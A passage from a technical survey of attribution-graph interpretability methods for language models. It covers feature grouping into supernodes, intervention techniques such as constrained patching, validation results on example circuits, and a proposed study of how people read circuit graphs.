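On five prompts with Gemma-2-2B, Birardi's reduced graphs had an average completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs, and an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70. Birardi presents the lower replacement score as a deliberate trade-off for a readable graph, but it means that nearly half of the influence on the output starts at nodes counted as errors in the reduced graph.

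Neither score shows whether the groups are right, because both depend on which features the reader keeps and wouldn't change if t1 were merged with t2. Birardi acknowledges this. On the Michael Jordan prompt, three ways of grouping the same 39 features gave nearly identical scores.

Birardi compared the groupings themselves by measuring how similar the activity patterns of each group's features were across the probes. The score was 0.762 for probe prompting and 0.130 for clustering by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The test covers only one circuit, and it is biased towards probe prompting because that method forms its groups from the same probe responses that the test measures. Probe prompting's rules also rely on a list of English function words, and the method found no valid groups for a French prompt when the probes were in English.

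The 2025 paper had no interventions. A revised version by Birardi and Paulo, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, adds about 45,000 that swap one entity for another. Birardi and Paulo report that the labelled supernodes had the predicted effects in all four factual domains tested. These results are better evidence that the labels fit what the groups do, but they don't show that every feature belongs in its group. They also come from one small model and cover only factual questions.

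### Grouping with a language model

Patel and colleagues group features using only a language model, without probes. The model first briefly describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and finally merges or drops groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

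They tested the pipeline on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". In 97 of them, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, which is Alabama in this example. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for that step but the pipeline hadn't grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it.

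The 97 is a count of labels, so a supernode named "Alabama" could be counted even if it receives nothing from "Birmingham". The interventions show only that this supernode affects the answer. All the prompts also follow one pattern, and the instructions to the language model suit that pattern well because they tell the model to keep intermediate reasoning steps and to lean towards keeping related items such as neighbouring states.

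Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline's groupings of 15 graphs with people's. GPT-5 mini, the same language model that runs the pipeline, read a description of each supernode and had to pick its one member from ten features. It then had to pick the five texts, out of ten, that activate the supernode's members. Guessing would score 10% on the first task and 50% on the second.

| Grouping | Finds the member feature | Finds the matching texts |
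|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Pipeline on addition problems | 87% | 70% |

The pipeline's lead over people in the middle column may be weak evidence that its supernodes are better. The pipeline groups features by their descriptions, and the test checks whether descriptions match. A person who grouped features because they had similar edges, as with the three "Digital" features, could score lower even if the supernode was good.

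The last row is from a task where the groups were of little use. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the pipeline's 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, such as adding the last digits. About 65% named something in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. These groups passed the tests because their members were alike, but the groups didn't explain how the model adds.

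Patel and colleagues note that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features. It therefore could not tell t1 from t2 if both had the description "Texas". Its supernodes can save a reader much of the time spent naming and sorting, but the reader still has to check the members' edges before drawing arrows between the boxes.

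## Checking whether a circuit was read correctly

If an arrow from Texas to "say Austin" in a reader's diagram is wrong, the reader may have misread the graph, for example by merging two Texas features that aren't connected. Or the reader may have read the graph correctly, but the graph is unfaithful because the model computes its answer in some other way. A better display or more care can fix a misreading, but an unfaithful graph needs a better transcoder or a different method.

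To find a misreading, one compares the reader's answer with an answer computed from the graph. To find an unfaithful graph, one changes features inside the model and compares the result with what the graph implies. The two checks combine like this:

| | Interventions agree with the graph | Interventions disagree with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's answer matches the computed one | The reading is supported | The graph misdescribes the model |
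| Reader's answer doesn't match | The reader misread the graph | Both failed, though the reader may be right about the model by luck |

### Computed answers

An attribution graph is stored as a table of numbers, so software can compute the answers to most questions about it. In the table, B is the influence matrix, and a cut node is one that every route between two other nodes passes through.

| Task | Computed answer |
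|---|---|
| Find a feature's direct causes | The feature's row of raw edge weights, sorted by size, with signs |
| Find the tokens that reach it | The token entries in the feature's row of B |
| Find where two tokens' effects join | The shared descendant with the highest score, which is the smaller of the two tokens' influences on it |
| Find the strongest path | The path with the largest product of shares |
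| Find the cut nodes | The nodes that carry all of the start's influence on the end |

One question about the simplified Dallas graph is which feature, if any, lies on every route from the word "capital" to the "Austin" logit. The word's total influence on the logit is 0.228, and the products in the table show how much of it runs through each feature.

| Feature | Influence of "capital" on it | Its influence on the logit | Product | Share of 0.228 |
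|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0% |
| Say a capital | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.228 | 100% |
| Say Austin | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 74% |

The answer is "say a capital". Someone who answers "say Austin" has probably overlooked the direct edge from "say a capital" to the logit. "Texas" is a worse answer, because it isn't on any route from "capital".

The answer key has to come from the version of the graph that the reader saw. After pruning to 95% of the edge score, every route from "Dallas" goes through Texas, so a reader who says so has read the graph correctly. The full graph has a route that avoids Texas, and a second key made from it shows that pruning caused the error. The answer key should also allow for ties. Texas and "say a capital" each supply 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", so a reader may rank either first.

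Software can't compute whether a feature's label is right or whether a supernode is sensible, because both depend on meaning.

### How an intervention works

To test a graph against the model, Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a factor M and a range of layers. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, −1 reverses it and 2 doubles it.
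3. For each layer in the range, change only the feature's contribution to the MLP output:

```
new output = original output + (M − 1) × activation × decoder vector for that layer
```

4. Run the model with these outputs fixed up to the end of the range, and let the later layers respond. Keep the attention patterns at their recorded values.
5. Compare the later features and the output probabilities with their original values.

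The decoder vector is what the feature adds to a layer's output for each unit of activation. Reversing a feature (M = −1) changes the output twice as much as switching it off (M = 0), because the change is proportional to M − 1.

Subtracting a feature's decoder vector from each layer while the model runs normally can count the same effect twice. Suppose the feature contributes 2 units to the output of layer 2 and 2 units to the output of layer 3, and layer 3 produces its 2 units only in response to layer 2. Removing the contribution from layer 2 also removes the 2 units from layer 3, so subtracting another 2 there leaves −2 instead of 0. Constrained patching avoids this by setting layer 3 to its original output minus 2, whatever happens in layer 2.

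But fixed layers can't react to the change. In the acronym circuit, the "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through groups in layer 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing these features to level off before the range reached layer 13, then shrink as the range covered more of those groups. So a feature's measured effect depends partly on where the researcher ends the range.

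Their alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that they reflect the intervention. It includes more of the knock-on effects, but each conversion of the model's activity into features and back adds error. The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and also offers the constrained version, so a report of an intervention should name the method.

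Interventions need control runs. Some software replaces part of the model's activity with a reconstruction from features, and the reconstruction error alone can change the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses a run with the reconstruction but no features edited as its baseline. Another control edits the same number of randomly chosen features to check whether any edit of that size would have the same effect.

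### Which intervention tests which claim

An intervention is a poor test of a single edge. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear in both the graph and the experiment, so Ameisen and colleagues say that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. An intervention is guaranteed to confirm the edge if its layer range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input.

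If the graph has a chain from "Dallas" to Texas to "say Austin" to the logit, suppressing "Dallas" will weaken Texas almost automatically, so the more informative test is whether "say Austin" and the logit also weaken. They might not, because the model could compensate or use another mechanism.

The table matches the reader's claims with interventions. The matches follow from how interventions work, and not every row has a published example.

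| Claim | Intervention | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| A directly drives B | Suppress A | B weakens, which is weak support |
| A affects the output through B | Suppress A, then suppress A while holding B at its original value | The output changes the first time and mostly recovers the second |
| Two routes run in parallel | Suppress a step on each route in turn | The output changes both times, and the other route hardly does |
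| A join needs both inputs | Suppress each input in turn | The joining feature switches off both times |
| The model can bypass a step | Suppress the step, then the step and the start together | The second suppression changes the output further |
| A step carries particular information | Replace its features with those from a matching prompt | The output changes to suit the other prompt |
| There is no path from A to B | Suppress A | B doesn't change |

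The last row matters because the graph may lack a path that the model has, either because pruning removed it or because it runs through an error node. Published tests tend to check the arrows in a diagram, and fewer check whether connections missing from the diagram are also absent from the model.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count against the claim. According to Birardi and Paulo, Hanna and Ameisen did this when they studied whether models plan rhyming words, by requiring that a feature for the planned word be active before the model wrote that word and have a causal effect on it.

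### The acronym and addition tests

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode in turn and measured the total activity of the others as a fraction of its original value. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for that word's first letter, but this result is not very informative because direct edges connect the two. A more informative result is that "say DA_", one step further on, weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics".

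Reversing "say DA_" or "say _A" barely affected the output, and the researchers saw a clear effect from "say _A" only when they changed its factor to −5. For each supernode, they also chose the end of the layer range that lowered the "DAG" logit most. Both choices make an effect easier to find, so the tests support the direction of the arrows but can't show how much each step contributes in normal operation.

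The addition circuit for "36+59=" allowed a more precise test because it has separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum. Reversing the last-digit feature of either number left the size path mostly intact, and reversing the features for either number's approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. If a single path computed the whole answer, disrupting one part would probably have disrupted the other.

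The model's wrong answers are less clear evidence. It answered 98 with the final 6 suppressed and 91 with the final 9 suppressed. Both answers kept the 9 in the tens place, as expected with the size path intact. If the model added the remaining digit to itself, the answers would end in 8 (from 9 + 9) and 2 (from 6 + 6), so only the 98 fits. Two random digits would match at least one of these predictions 19% of the time, so the 98 alone is weak evidence for this idea.

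Suppressing later steps made the model's answers less precise. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the answers spread over a range of five numbers. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range, perhaps because a feature for sums near 92 was still active.

### How far graphs and models agree

These case studies changed whole groups of features and mainly checked whether others rose or fell. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". Their test on single features, which gave the correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effects, was broader. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse. Because influence has no sign, the test compared only the size of the effects and couldn't show whether a graph had their direction right.

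They also made the same change in the real model and in the replacement model that the graph describes, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and the normalised error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. As the differences compounded over more layers, the replacement model's response became gradually less accurate in direction and could be badly wrong in size. A claim that links neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than one that links the first layer to the last, which should be checked by testing the steps in between.

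The case studies also use a favourable sample of prompts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Texas experiment in Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activity, restricting both changes to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. The paper gives two wordings of the prompt, so it is unclear which one produced these numbers. The factors are also large, because multiplying by −4 changes the Texas features five times as much as switching them off. The experiment extends the result to another model, but it is not fully independent because three of the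 four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation.

*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the graphs for 86 targets in the image model FLUX.1. In each graph, the researchers switched off the 30 features with the most influence on the other features, one at a time, and compared the measured effects on the others with the predicted influence. Among feature pairs with low or moderate predicted influence, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more even when the predictions were similar. The targets came from the paper's case studies, so they aren't an independent sample either.

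*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which examines whether a model can report that researchers have artificially activated a concept inside it, gives a clear example of interventions disagreeing with a ranking of features. The researchers ranked features by their direct effect on the answer "Yes", which corresponds to reading the top of the logit's input list in an attribution graph. Ablating the 200 features that promoted "Yes" most made no meaningful difference to how often the model detected the concept, but ablating fewer than 200 features with a negative direct effect cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Ranking by influence over all paths might have done better, but the researchers could see the problem only by intervening.

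The survey found no separate audit of whether attribution graphs or cross-layer transcoders are faithful, although such audits exist for sparse autoencoders, an older way of finding features.

### People and language models as readers

Only one published user study seems to have tested people on a page for reading circuits. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application with one page for circuits and two for other analysis methods, each with explanations written by a language model that can read images. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices averaged 95% correct, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

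Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that the system lowered barriers for beginners. But almost everyone got almost everything right, so the scores are weak evidence for this. The questions may have been easy, or the students may have found the answers in the written explanations without reading the graph. The 12 participants in the *ConceptViz* user study explored single features, not circuits.

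Eidt and Feldhus also had the language model list the factual claims in its own explanations, then compared each claim with the underlying data. Of 308 claims about circuits, 297 (96%) passed. The paper's text also mentions "uniformly perfect scores" for circuits, which contradicts its table. The model received a summary of the main numbers along with the picture, so the test doesn't show that it can read a drawing. The same model judged the claims that software couldn't check directly. The score covers only the claims the model made, so an explanation that left out the main path could still score 100%.

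The survey describes a harder test from the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. For each of ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, a language model had to work out which one would steer a prompt. The score was the right feature's position in the model's ranking, scaled so that first place was 0 and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
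| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, which suggests that edges contain information missing from a feature's label. But in a group of four, a score of 0.355 means an average rank of about 2, compared with 2.5 for guessing, and ten groups are too few for a firm comparison.

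### A design for a study of circuit readers

None of this shows how often people misread attribution graphs, or on which tasks. The following experiment could. It has eight tasks, covering all four groups in Lee and colleagues' taxonomy:

| Category | Question | Version whose answer is "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency | Which token feeds this feature most strongly by a direct edge? | Only features and error nodes feed it |
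| Accessibility | How much of this feature's input comes from this token, directly or indirectly? | No path |
| Common connection | At which feature do the effects of these two tokens join? | They join only at the logit |
| Connectivity | What is the strongest path between these two nodes? | No path |
| Connectivity | Which feature does every route between these nodes pass through? | Some route avoids each feature |
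| Attribute-based | Which feature lowers this logit most? | All its inputs raise it |
| Browsing | Follow these four features in order, return to the second and name its strongest other target | One of the links is missing |
| Overview | Roughly what share of the output comes from error nodes? | |

Readers answer each question with one of three displays. The first is a drawing in which they can highlight a node's links. The second lists each node's inputs and outputs separately, sorted by weight. The third shows computed results, such as influence and the strongest path, from which the reader has to pick the right one. The graphs have either 55 or 236 nodes, the sizes that Ameisen and colleagues got for one prompt at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95. Eight tasks, three displays and two sizes make 48 items, each on a different graph. Across readers, every graph appears with every display, so a hard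 graph doesn't put one display at a disadvantage.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) has a useful study design, although it concerns written solutions to school maths problems. Each of its 129 students reviewed ten solutions in one of four formats, including a graph, and the researchers had inserted errors into some of the solutions. Experienced circuit readers are scarce, so here each person should use all three displays, in one of the six possible orders. With four people per order, 24 readers would give 384 answers per display. If all answers were independent, that would give about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. One person's answers aren't independent, so more readers would be better. A second group of 24 students would show whether experience matters.

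A quarter of the items should have the answer "none" and be scored separately, because a reader who always names a path or a node could get 75% overall while getting all 12 of these items wrong. Such items are hard to find in real graphs, because most early nodes in a dense graph reach most later ones. Items could ask whether a token influences a feature earlier in the text, but anyone who knows that this is impossible can answer without looking at the graph. The researchers can instead delete edges until the entry in B is zero. The edited graph no longer describes the model, but it can still test reading. Other items can use a supernode that appears to join two nodes although no member is connected to both, so readers have to look inside it to find that there is no path.

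The items also have to stop readers from taking shortcuts. Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can guess the main route without reading the graph, so some graphs should contradict the expected story or have neutral labels. In some path questions, the strongest first step should lead away from the strongest path, to catch readers who always click on the top entry. In a few items with computed results, the highlighted number should be the wrong quantity for the question, such as direct effect when the question is about total influence, to test whether readers notice.

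The experiment should record three things for each answer:

- **Accuracy.** Partly right answers should get partial credit. In the Dallas graph, the route from "Dallas" through Texas straight to the logit has a strength of 0.14, compared with 0.196 for the strongest path, so it would score 71%.
- **Time.** The results should show time and accuracy together, since people who give up can be fast, as in the earlier experiments with matrices.
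- **Confidence.** Readers say how sure they are, from 0 to 100%. Squaring the gap between confidence and the result gives 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence and 0.36 for one at 60%, so the average penalises confident mistakes.

Bae and colleagues criticise network experiments for relying on time and accuracy, which don't explain why one drawing works better than another. Eye tracking could help explain errors in reading circuits, for example by showing whether a reader who missed an input had looked at it. With the lists, a record of clicks would do the same. Bae and colleagues point out that eye tracking doesn't capture what people take in at a glance or remember, and neither do clicks. Asking readers to redraw a path after the graph disappears would give some indication of memory.

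Researchers could give language models the same test, with the drawing as an image and the lists as text. The models' answers would show whether they read the graph or rely on the labels. The check by Eidt and Feldhus couldn't separate the two.

Finally, the readers could use a few unedited graphs to predict which of five features will weaken, and which won't change, if researchers suppress another feature. The researchers would then run the intervention in the model. They could compare each prediction with both the graph's answer key and the model's behaviour, so that every wrong prediction falls into one cell of the table at the start of this section.
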